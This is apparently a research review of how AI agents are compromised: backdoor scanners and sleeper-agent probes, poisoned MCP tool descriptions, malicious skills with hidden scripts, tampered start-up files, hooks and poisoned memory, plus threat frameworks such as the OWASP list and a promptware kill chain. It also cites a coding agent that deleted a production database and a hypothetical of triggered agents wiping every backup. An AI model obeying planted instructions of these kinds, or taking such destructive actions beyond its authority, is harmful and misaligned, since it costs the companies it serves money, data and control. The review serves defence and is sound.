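A defender who can't guess the trigger from outside can look for signs of it inside the model, given access to the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to do this. Models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them, so the scanner can get them to repeat parts of it. The trigger also has a distinctive effect on a model's output probabilities and on its attention (the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others). The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

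According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, which is a more varied behaviour. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These are good results for a method that needs no retraining and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. All 13 could easily pass even if the true rate were 10% or more. The false-alarm rate matters because most downloaded models are presumably clean. If one in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would produce about 20 false alarms for each real case.

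The scanner also works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of the scanner's premises, that a poisoned model will reveal its training data, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. The researchers have a rival method and did not test the complete scanner, but their result suggests that a trigger based on meaning leaves a much fainter trace than a fixed string.

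Defenders can also try to detect the switch from one policy to the other while the model is running, without first finding the trigger. Matsuoka cites experiments on sleeper-agent models in which a simple probe of the model's internal activity achieved an AUROC above 99%. Given one random case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

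Both results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. An attacker who knew about a probe could train the model to evade it. *LLM Forensics* also found that the features that detect a trigger aren't necessarily the ones that control the behaviour, so switching off the trigger-detecting features may not disable the backdoor.

Detectors can also fail by flagging harmless activity. Boisvert and colleagues tested a published method called Watch the Weights, which learns what normal activity looks like in a fine-tuned model and flags anything unusual. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, because the data it had learnt from didn't match the agent's real work closely enough.

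*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

### Who could do this to a frontier model?

The experiments that trained agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Many companies instead rent a frontier model hosted by its developer, and very few people can alter its weights. An attacker would have to work for the developer, break into its systems, or get poisoned text into its training data, and the backdoor would then have to survive the rest of training. Sending the agent a hostile email is far easier. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case, up to 5 August 2026, of investigators confirming a learnt backdoor in a released model's weights.

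The lack of confirmed cases is a good reason for a company that uses an unmodified, hosted frontier model to worry about prompt injection first. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because hardly any reliable tools exist for confirming a case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, so the company has to rely on the developer's own checks.

The objection is much weaker for a company that adapts models or downloads adapted ones. Zhang and Pei's attacker only has to fine-tune an open model, upload it to a public site and advertise it as a specialist assistant. A company that fine-tunes a model on purchased traces trusts everyone who contributed to them. If it collects the traces itself by having a teacher model browse the web, it trusts the owner of every page the teacher visits. A frontier developer that gathered data this way might face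 the same risk, although nobody has published a test at that scale.

A backdoor is also hard to contain. Anyone who discovers the trigger can use it, as Matsuoka points out, so every deployment of the model shares the vulnerability. Withdrawing the model wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, quantised or built into something else.

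## How can tampered tools, skills and settings take over an agent?

An agent can be compromised even if its model is sound and its user is honest, because the harness determines what the model reads and what actions its output triggers. An attacker can influence both by tampering with the tools, skills and settings that people add to the harness.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, treat the harness as two functions:

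c = φ(τ, m, s)

a = ψ(y, τ, m, s)

Here τ is the history of the task so far, m is the agent's memory, and s is its installed skills, plugins and tool descriptions. The function φ assembles the text c that the model reads. The model produces an output y, and ψ either converts y into an action a or blocks it. Poisoned memory alters m. A tampered tool or skill alters s. This can change what the model reads or what an action does when it runs, without changing the model's weights.

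### What people plug into an agent

A tool description is a short text that gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A supplier runs an MCP server that offers one or more tools. When the harness connects, the server sends its tool descriptions, and the harness adds them to the text the model reads, before the user has asked for anything. If the model later requests a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. Within a year of MCP's introduction, developers had set up tens of thousands of these servers.

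A skill is a folder of files for a particular job, such as making slides. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions for the agent, and the folder may also include scripts. Claude Code has supported skills since October 2025, and other coding agents have adopted them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, point out that MCP tools run on separately managed servers, whereas a skill runs on the user's computer with all the user's privileges.

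Many harnesses also add a start-up instruction file to the model's standing instructions at the beginning of every session. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call.

### Instructions in a tool description

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a file. The agent has a trusted file tool and a tool from another supplier that supposedly performs security checks. The security tool's description contains a rule that the agent must read the user's private login key before any file operation. The agent treats this as a normal requirement and uses the trusted file tool to read the key. It never calls the security tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted one.

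*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases of this kind, built around the tools of 45 real MCP servers. In some, the poisoned description instead changed a detail of a legitimate request, such as the recipient of an email. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused more than 3% of the attacks.

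These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are probably out of date. A more durable finding is that hostile instructions from tests of ordinary prompt injection almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. An instruction in an email arrives in the middle of a task, but one in a tool description takes effect only when the right task comes up. The successful descriptions therefore specified when to act, what harmful action to take, and a plausible reason for taking it. A model that resists hostile emails may not resist hostile descriptions as well.

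The person who approves a tool may see much less than the model does. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, describes instructions in a tool's description that the model reads but the user interface doesn't show. An attacker can also disguise these instructions with invisible or lookalike characters, so even someone who reads the full description might miss them.

A tool's description can also lead agents to choose it over a safer tool. In one attack in *MCPXKIT* (2025), the malicious tool's description claimed that the original method was out of date, and agents switched to the malicious tool more than 80% of the time. Each test ran only ten times, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. They recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language.

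### A component that changes after approval

An MCP server sends its tool descriptions when the harness connects, so its operator can pass review with a harmless description and send a different one a week later. The agent then reads the new description, but the reviewer has seen only the old one and has no reason to look again unless the harness compares the two and reports the difference.

The operator could also keep the tool's description and change the code on the server. Nothing on the company's computers would change, and the agent would see a difference only in the results. This can happen even if the original supplier is honest, because an attacker who steals the supplier's account can make the same change.

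What a skill does can change even if its files stay the same. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 118 involved downloading and running code from elsewhere. Whoever controls the download address can replace that code at any time. The six agencies' list of risks from third-party components includes tools that load new packages while running.

Surveys of public registries mostly examine a skill only once, so they can't show how often attackers change a component after someone has approved it.

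### A skill that works but also does something else

One malicious skill that Liu and colleagues found was a working calculator whose script also opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. An email skill secretly copied every message to an attacker. A workflow skill called Flow Nexus collected passwords and keys and sent them to an address disguised as an analytics service. In 115 of the 157 skills, the reviewers found at least one capability that nobody could have inferred from the documentation.

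The user sees the expected result, such as a correct sum or a sent email. The agent reads the instructions in SKILL.md and the script's output, but not the script's code unless it opens the file. A skill can therefore keep its harmful part in a file that the model never reads, whereas the harmful part of a poisoned tool description has to be in text that the model reads.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using 12 different models on 110 tasks built from real malicious skills. One version of the tasks kept the skills in their original form, while the other moved the harmful actions out of the readable instructions and into scripts.

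With the original skills, unsafe outcomes occurred in up to 37.3% of tasks, depending on the model. When the harmful actions were in scripts, the average across all 12 models was 62%. The rate rose from 13.7% to 76.5% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 29.4% to 82.4% for Kimi-K2.5. Many of these agents could evidently reject a malicious skill when they could read what it would do, but they didn't inspect the scripts before running them.

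Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for awareness of malicious skills than for preventing harm from them, so in some tasks it identified the threat but didn't prevent the damage.

### An instruction that loads at every start

Every session loads the start-up instruction file, so an attacker who can edit it doesn't have to rely on a memory search to retrieve the poisoned text. In the earlier example, the poisoned record affected only about 10 of the next 200 sessions because the harness rarely retrieved it. If the same instruction were in a start-up file and the model still obeyed it half the time, it would affect about 100 of them.

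The instruction appears among the agent's standing instructions, where it looks like something the company wrote. The user sees only her own request and the agent's reply. A reviewer could find the instruction by opening the file, but settings files are easy to overlook, especially if they arrive in a folder with hundreds of other files. Starting a new session doesn't remove the instruction, because the harness reads the file again.

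A malicious hook is harder for the agent to resist because the harness runs the command itself. The model may never see the command and has no chance to refuse it.

An attacker can sometimes get an agent to make these changes to itself. Li and colleagues tested 77 attacks spread over several sessions, in which early requests planted a poisoned skill or memory and later requests that looked harmless activated it. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 51% of tasks on average, and in 24.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. But the attacker in these tests was the agent's own user, so the results don't show how often an outsider could do the same.

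### Persuasion or ordinary malicious code?

Matsuoka distinguishes hidden instructions in a harness from ordinary malware in an agent's software because the two can have identical results but leave different evidence and require different defences. A poisoned tool description or start-up instruction works only if the model follows it. Better training might help the model ignore it, but a malware scanner would find no malicious code. Once a malicious script or hook is running, it doesn't need the model's compliance, so a better model can't stop it, though a scanner might detect it and an isolated environment could contain it.

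The type of file an attack is in doesn't determine whether it works by persuasion. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 flaws in the malicious skills they studied and found 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md, compared with 8.5% in scripts. Only 209 of the 632 were instruction-level attacks, such as overriding the user's wishes or hiding directives, so at least 323 of the flaws in SKILL.md must have been something else, such as a written command to download and run a program.

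The attackers also tended to specialise. In 110 skills, they used downloaded code without trying to override the agent's instructions. In 16, they tried to override the instructions without using downloaded code, and in only eight did they do both. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a separate collection, also found that code attacks made up the large majority of malicious skills in public registries and that prompt injection was rare.

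A company that only tests whether its model resists hostile text would therefore miss most of the malicious skills found so far. The proportions could change, because code scanners can't detect malicious skills that contain only persuasive text.

### How many public skills are malicious?

These surveys all collected skills from public registries, but they selected them in different ways.

| Survey | Where the skills came from | Flagged as suspicious | Confirmed malicious | How the researchers confirmed them |
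|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills in two registries | 4,287 | 157 | Running them in isolation, then review by two people |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | Seven registries | 620 | 400 | Manual review |
| *MalSkillBench* | ClawHub and similar sites, starting from skills already reported | Not applicable | 703 | Manual verification |

Of these results, only Liu and colleagues' can be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. They collected the skills in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help examine the written instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 suspicious skills in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for behaviour such as sending those credentials to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 candidates this produced and counted a skill as malicious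 only if both agreed. The registries later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious.

About one skill in 627 in the survey was malicious. If a company installed 50 skills at random, it would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.9984^50). But companies don't choose at random, and the survey doesn't show how many people had installed the malicious ones.

The true number could be much higher. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and they ran each of the others for only 60 seconds. When they re-examined a sample of 413 suspicious but unconfirmed skills, they judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which would imply about 78 more overall. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated in that time. If even a tenth of those were malicious, the total would more than triple.

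Surveys that count suspicious patterns without running the code give far higher figures. Liu and colleagues cite one that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and another, by Cisco, that rated 10.7% as critical. A pattern search alone can't distinguish a password manager from a skill that steals passwords, because both have to read passwords.

The other two collections better show where existing defences fail. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. *MalSkillBench* looked for more skills by the same authors as known malicious ones, and traced all 703 skills to 50 accounts. Blocking an account may therefore remove many malicious skills at once, although its owner can open another. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, one actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

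The size of a research dataset is weak evidence of the size of the threat. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which pools public collections, includes 3,944 malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*. At most 730 of those came from registries or the test suites of existing scanners, and researchers generated the rest.

### Are poisoned skills worse than hostile emails?

Two studies tested skill poisoning alongside other attacks, using tasks from the same set. Li and colleagues created the set and published results for 12 models in June 2026. In August, Ruan and colleagues used a held-out portion of the tasks to test defences for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents without added defences.

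| Route | Average of 12 models (June) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in outside content | 9% | 20.5% |
| Poisoned memory | 42% | 63.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 62% (harmful actions in scripts) | 60.5% |
| Harmful requests from the user | 35% | 66.3% |

Poisoned skills succeeded far more often than hostile emails and web pages in both studies. But the skill tests start with the poisoned skill already installed, and the memory tests with the memory already poisoned. If an attacker had a 1% chance of getting a company to install the skill, the overall chance of success would be about 0.6%, well below the success rate of hostile emails, which anyone can send. However, an installed skill can act every time the agent uses it.

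The June figures also depend on a language model's judgement. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to score every agent, including the top-ranked one, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They chose it as the judge because its scores matched human scores most closely in a small trial, but a second judge would have made the ranking more convincing.

A model's security score can also vary with the harness. When Li and colleagues ran eight of the models in three different harnesses, the average scores were almost the same across harnesses, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 out of 100 in one and 43.8 in another. A company therefore can't assume a model's published result will hold in the company's own harness.

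Ruan and colleagues tested three existing defences added to the harness, which reduced the success rate of poisoned skills from 60.5% to between 39.5% and 54.3%. Their own system repeatedly analyses failed defences and rewrites the agent's security guidance and its rules for blocking actions. The paper gives both 7.4% and 10.2% as the attack success rate with this system. Most of the improvement came from the guidance, which alone cut the rate to 12.3%, compared with 45.7% for the blocking rules alone.

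The system had learnt from other tasks in the same benchmark, so it may do less well against unfamiliar skills. Three researchers worked on both the benchmark and the defence, so the test was not independent.

### Fixed versions and review

A company can prevent unnoticed changes by locking each component to its approved version. When a reviewer approves a file or description, the harness calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The harness then blocks any version with a different hash until someone has reviewed the change.

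This would stop the MCP operator who swaps a description after approval. It wouldn't stop a component that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it, or detect a change to code on the supplier's server. It also wouldn't cover code that a skill downloads while running. The company can close some of these gaps by running its own copy of the MCP server and rejecting skills that download code.

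Locking components to specific versions also delays security patches, since those come as new versions. The six agencies recommend keeping components up to date and allowing only approved versions that someone regularly checks, so a company has to review updates quickly enough to do both.

Reviewers need to see the exact text the model receives, including hidden characters and comments that disappear when a document is formatted for reading, and they need to check what the scripts do. A company could use Liu and colleagues' method and run each new version of a skill in isolation with fake credentials, but a one-minute test would miss a skill that waits a week before acting.

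### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a component with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the files and that the files haven't changed since. If the public key really belongs to the publisher and nobody has stolen the private key, the signature proves that the component came from the publisher.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the component behaves well. The author of the malicious calculator could have signed it.

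Signatures could still have helped against the actor who imitated well-known brands, because he couldn't have signed with those brands' keys. But he could have signed with his own, so signatures help only if the harness checks that the key belongs to the brand. The six agencies use the term "squatting" for publishing malicious tools under legitimate or similar names.

Signatures also cover each component separately, but a poisoned description in one tool can change how an agent uses another. In the *MCPTox* example of a changed email recipient, the email tool's signature would remain valid and its code would work correctly, but the agent would give it the wrong address.

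### Private registries

A private registry holds the company's own copies of approved components, and the harness installs components only from there. This protects against squatting and sudden changes to a public registry. The company still needs to review what it copies, since copying an entire public registry would copy its malicious skills too. Limits on what each tool can access would still matter because reviewers may miss something.

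The six agencies recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a piece of software. If a component later turns out to be malicious, the company can use these records to find which of its agents have it.

Start-up files and hooks need similar controls, but they are harder to lock down because employees often have good reasons to edit them. A company could let employees propose changes and have someone else approve them before the harness loads the new version. The agent shouldn't be able to approve changes to these files, because an attacker who hijacked it with one email could then make their instructions permanent.

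## Which threat models describe a compromised agent?

An attacker can reach an agent through what it reads, its memory, its model's weights or its harness, and few companies can defend all of these equally well. A threat model helps a company choose which to prioritize by describing what the company wants to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can already do, and how the attacker could use that to cause harm.

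A threat model for a compromised agent has to specify the assets at risk, the attacker's starting access, the entry route, how long the compromise persists, what authority the attacker gains, and how easily anyone would notice. In a variant of the procurement example, the attacker poisons the agent's memory instead of tampering with its invoice tool. The attacker poses as the furniture supplier and emails a new account number, which the agent saves as a fact. Six weeks later the supplier's genuine invoice for $40,000 arrives, the harness retrieves the false record, and the agent pays the attacker.

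The asset is the company's money. The attacker starts with only an email address and gets in through a message that the agent saves to memory. The compromise lasts until somebody deletes that memory, but has no effect until this supplier sends an invoice. The attacker can then use the agent's authority to pay suppliers. Detection is unlikely because the email and the payment both look routine and occur in separate sessions, and only a record of where each memory came from would connect them.

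### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) credit hundreds of contributors and describe reviews by national cyber security agencies in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Sotiropoulos (2026) defines each category in *Agentic Security*, and the last column of the table below applies the categories to the poisoned memory.

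| Category | What it covers | Does the procurement case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text steers the agent towards someone else's aims | Partly: the money goes to the attacker, but the agent is still trying to pay the supplier |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone benefits from authority that the agent inherited or should not have | Yes, as a confused deputy |
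| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or models change the agent's behaviour | No |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | No |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or documents steers later behaviour | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | No |
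| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Only if other agents rely on the false record |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Only if a person approves the payment |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Compromised or misaligned agents depart from their purpose | Loosely |

The memory category describes the case best. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-leader of that category, defines the central problem as agents carrying untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. But Sotiropoulos classifies an almost identical fraud under ASI09. In his example, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the payment.

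ASI10 is the category closest to insider threats, since Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as "acting as autonomous insider threats", but it fits the procurement agent badly. That agent hasn't developed a purpose of its own and would behave well if someone corrected one account number. His example of a rogue agent is a coding agent that deleted a production database at the software company Replit without any attacker involved. A company that files an incident under ASI10 therefore still doesn't know whether to look for an attacker or a fault in the agent.

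PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* offers a way to reconcile the categories. ASI10 covers how an agent behaves after it has gone wrong, while a goal hijack or a tampered component may be what started it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* likewise describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally people trusting the agent too much. On this reading, one case can correctly fall into five categories, but the list doesn't record the order of events, so the company has to work that out itself.

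### Frameworks built around the attacker

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, staying in or causing harm. In these terms, the procurement case involved a prompt injection for entry, a poisoned memory for persistence, and financial harm as the result. The security company Trend Micro noted in 2024 that accidental risks often come from a weakness and not from one of ATLAS's attack techniques. The company in the procurement case created such a weakness when it let one agent both change bank details and approve payments. That decision was not an attack, but it did more than anything else to make the fraud possible.

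NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It would classify the case as an attack on a deployed generative model by someone who controls content the model reads and wants to corrupt its output. This describes the attacker's starting access precisely. The taxonomy also records what the attacker knows, which matters because many of the memory attacks in published experiments relied on detailed knowledge of the agent. But it was designed for attacks on models, so it is much less informative about what a finance system will let the agent do afterwards.

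Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose a sequence made for language models. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and a "kill chain" is a series of steps that an attack passes through, any of which a defender might interrupt. There are seven:

1. Initial access, when the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation, when a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
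3. Reconnaissance, when the injected prompt has the model look for files, tools and other opportunities.
4. Persistence, when the text survives into later sessions.
5. Command and control, when the compromised agent fetches fresh instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement, when the compromise spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective, such as stealing data or money.

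The furniture fraud needs only initial access, persistence and the final payment. The agent has no reason to refuse to save a supplier's account number or pay an invoice, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. He already knows what he wants, so he has nothing to investigate. Brodt and colleagues describe their chain as a tool for structured thinking and say attackers may skip or merge its stages.

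"Privilege escalation" is a confusing name when the attacker is exploiting an insider. In this framework, a privilege is something the model can do but has learnt or been told not to do. The procurement agent's employer gave it privileges in the usual sense, which are its rights in the finance system. Such rights appear in the kill chain mainly as a limit on how much harm the final stage can do.

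Its account of persistence is more useful. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text that stays in a document or mailbox until a search retrieves it from text in a long-term memory that the application inserts into every conversation. They write that the second kind guarantees reactivation. However, the procurement agent loads only the memory entries that seem relevant to its task, so the false record in its memory still has to be retrieved. Even then, the model may not obey an instruction it has loaded.

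The researchers also applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and found that later attacks passed through more stages. The abstract reports at least 21 cases with four or more stages and the introduction at least 15; their table of cases supports the higher figure. The cases are good evidence that attacks with this many stages are possible, but weaker evidence of a trend among criminals, because they are prominent cases and many are researchers' demonstrations. The number of stages is also a poor guide to severity, since three can be enough to cause a $40,000 loss.

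### The six agencies' categories

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks by whether the problem lies in a system's privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, or accountability. The procurement case falls under almost all of these. The agent has too many privileges, and its design includes no check on what enters its memory. A malicious actor exploits its behaviour, and other agents may trust its output because of how the company connected them. It is then hard to establish from the logs what caused the payment.

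The guidance's accountability category covers detection better than the other frameworks do. It includes long chains of delegation, tools that act outside the monitored area, and logs too large and repetitive for anyone to use. The guidance is less helpful on how long a compromise lasts. It treats memory as a source of untrusted text, but none of its five categories addresses duration. The agencies don't present the categories as a complete threat model, and advise organisations to use OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS for that.

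This table compares how directly each framework deals with the six elements.

| | OWASP list | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | Six agencies | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | In examples | As types of harm | As types of violation | In scenarios | As types of harm |
| Starting access | In examples | Partly | Yes | In scenarios | Partly |
| Entry route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
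| Persistence | One category | Yes | Mainly for training data | No separate category | Yes |
| Authority gained | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes | Little |
| Detectability | For some categories | As evasion techniques | Little | Yes | As evasion techniques |

Where OWASP does cover detection, it focuses on visible failures. SC Media reports that the signs of a cascading failure include rapid spread, effects on other customers, and loops that repeat unsafe actions. A compromised agent that made one wrong payment to a familiar supplier would show none of these signs.

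### Which conditions must coincide?

Matsuoka instead asks which conditions must hold at the same time for a compromise to cause lasting damage across many agents. The paper calls this scenario "Order 66", after the order in *Star Wars* that activates implants in a trusted army. In its hypothetical example, a popular skill or shared memory record contains a hidden rule. Months later, a phrase in an ordinary incident email activates the rule, and agents across the organisation try to delete every repository and backup they can reach.

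The model has six core conditions, which also work as a checklist for the procurement agent.

| Condition | Meaning | In the procurement case |
|---|---|---|
| I, implant | A malicious rule or record is present | The false account number |
| D, dormancy | It survives until needed | Nobody deletes it for six weeks |
| T, activation | Something sets it off | The supplier's next invoice |
| A, authority | The agent can take a consequential action | It may approve $40,000 |
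| W, reachable target | Something valuable lies within that authority | The finance system will pay the new account |
| U, failed recovery | Nobody contains or repairs the damage in time | The bank can't get the money back |

One person may plant the rule and another may activate it, as the innocent supplier does in the procurement case. Separating the two steps also makes each look less suspicious.

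The attack, as Matsuoka defines it, requires all six conditions. For example, a chatbot with no tools might contain an implant and receive the trigger, but it could only produce misleading text. An agent in an isolated workspace could delete the files there, but the organisation would restore them from a snapshot. A group of agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no independent backups could satisfy every condition.

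U is defined in terms of damage to a whole group of agents, so good recovery keeps the first deletion from becoming permanent or widespread but doesn't undo it. The model is therefore slightly awkward for a single fraud, where the first payment may be all the attacker wanted.

### Deriving a cut set

To do widespread damage, the attacker also has to reach many agents. Matsuoka describes three routes, where ∧ means "and", and C means that all six core conditions hold:

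Q_pre = C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T

Q_seed = C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T

Q_worm = C ∧ R_P

In Q_pre, a shared model, adapter or skill carries the implant to many agents (R_I), and the trigger later reaches many of them (R_T). In Q_seed, the agents are clean when the company installs them. The attacker plants the rule afterwards, perhaps in a shared memory (R_S), and the trigger again has to reach many agents. In Q_worm, compromised agents pass the attack to one another (R_P), so the attacker needs to compromise only one at first.

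A group of conditions is a defensive cut set if preventing all of them closes every route, and it is minimal if leaving out any one would reopen a route. Since C appears in all three formulas, preventing any one of I, D, T, A, W or U closes every route, so each of these six conditions is a minimal cut set by itself.

Suppose the defender can't be sure of preventing any of those. Q_worm's only other condition is R_P, so the cut set must include it. Preventing R_T closes both of the other routes, Q_pre and Q_seed, which gives {R_T, R_P}. If the defender can't prevent R_T, they have to close Q_pre by preventing R_I and Q_seed by preventing R_S, which gives {R_I, R_S, R_P}. There are no other minimal sets.

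The result shows why some popular defences are incomplete. Scanning models and skills before installation prevents R_I at best, and an attacker can still poison memory later. Filtering incoming messages may prevent R_T, but agents could still infect one another.

For a company with 50 procurement agents, {R_T, R_P} is hardly practical, because the trigger is a genuine invoice, which the company wants its agents to receive. It could instead check every installed component, control what enters memory and isolate the agents from one another. Or it could prevent W by having the finance system pay only accounts on a list that no agent can influence. The list would stop this fraud however the false account number got in, including through a tampered invoice tool.

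Matsuoka prefers controls of this kind for the same reason. Preventing an implant or its activation requires a person or program to recognise malicious meaning, whereas ordinary software outside the model can enforce limits on authority, targets and recovery. These limits have to be enforced outside the model because a list of permissions that the model interprets for itself may fail along with the model.

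Cut sets treat each condition as either prevented or not, but most real defences are partial. For example, a checklist that keeps most false records out of memory makes an attack less likely but doesn't cut the route. A cut set also covers only the routes and harms that somebody thought to include. The list of approved accounts, for instance, doesn't stop the agent from leaking contracts.

### Can a compromise spread by itself?

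A compromise that spreads by the worm route could keep spreading between agents or die out. Matsuoka divides agents into networked ones, which can write messages or shared data, and more isolated ones, which still use some of what the networked agents produce. The next table gives the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises before somebody removes it.

| Source of the compromise | Networked agents compromised | Isolated agents compromised |
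|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 (0.35 with controls) | 0.40 (0.08 with controls) |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 (0.10 with controls) | 0.45 (0.12 with controls) |

All of these numbers are synthetic. Matsuoka chose them to illustrate the method, and they don't come from a real company or an experiment.

Without controls, 100 compromised networked agents would compromise 75 networked and 40 isolated agents on average, or 115 in total. Those 115 would compromise about 126 more, and those 126 about 138. After a few rounds, each round is about 1.092 times as large as the one before. This growth factor is the spectral radius of the table, written ρ. If a, b, c and d are the four entries, read from left to right and top to bottom, then

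ρ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

Without controls, ρ is (1.20 + √0.97) / 2, or 1.092. A value above 1 means early spread sustains itself in expectation, though a given outbreak might still die out by chance. With controls, ρ is 0.381, and 100 compromised agents would lead to 43 more, then 17, then 6.

Neither kind of agent could sustain the spread alone, because a networked agent compromises only 0.75 others of its kind and an isolated agent only 0.45. The growth comes from agents of each kind compromising the other. When a and d are both below 1, this loop between the two kinds makes ρ exceed 1 exactly when

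bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here bc is 0.220 and the right-hand side is 0.1375. A security team that studied each kind separately would wrongly conclude that the company was safe.

The controls are message isolation, quarantined imports, settings that agents can't change, and faster removal of compromised agents. But the fall from 1.092 to 0.381 isn't evidence of how well they work, because Matsuoka also chose the lower numbers. Small changes can also reverse the conclusion. If a networked agent compromised 0.24 isolated agents instead of 0.40, and everything else stayed the same, ρ would be 0.993 and the spread would die out without any other controls. The calculation helps find loops that a single average would hide, but it can't predict an outbreak until somebody measures the inputs.

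It also leaves out attacks that can reach many agents without spreading between them, such as a poisoned skill that 50 agents install on the same day.

### Overlapping categories and missing likelihoods

Chu criticises frameworks that sort threats by type of attack, because they group problems that need different remedies. Tuned changes to a model's numerical inputs and a document that poisons an agent's memory might both count as "adversarial inputs", but a company would defend against the first in the model and the second in the memory system. Chu instead classifies threats by seven layers, from the model up to governance, and by the four timescales described earlier, which makes a grid of 28 cells. The poisoned procurement agent belongs in the memory layer and the cross-session column. Seven cells have no published defence, and three of those have documented attacks.

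The grid is better for deciding where to put a control, but its categories still overlap. Chu needed 144 assignments to place 116 papers because some belonged in more than one cell. A single person made all the assignments. Attacks on agents move between components, so any scheme that sorts by component will have to put some attacks in more than one category.

Overlap between OWASP categories does more harm in statistics than in a checklist. A company that considers the same fraud under both memory poisoning and privilege abuse may think of two useful controls. But if companies counted incidents by category, one could record a $40,000 fraud four or five times and another could record the same kind of fraud once, under whichever heading its analyst saw first, so their totals would not be comparable.

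None of these frameworks gives the likelihood of an attack, which is a more serious limitation for anyone setting a budget. The experiments on hijacking and poisoning measure how often an attack succeeds once somebody tries it, under conditions the researchers chose. A company also needs to know how often attackers will try it against agents like its own. OWASP's list is meant to be used with a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring Standard, but a severity score would not give the probability that somebody exploits a flaw.

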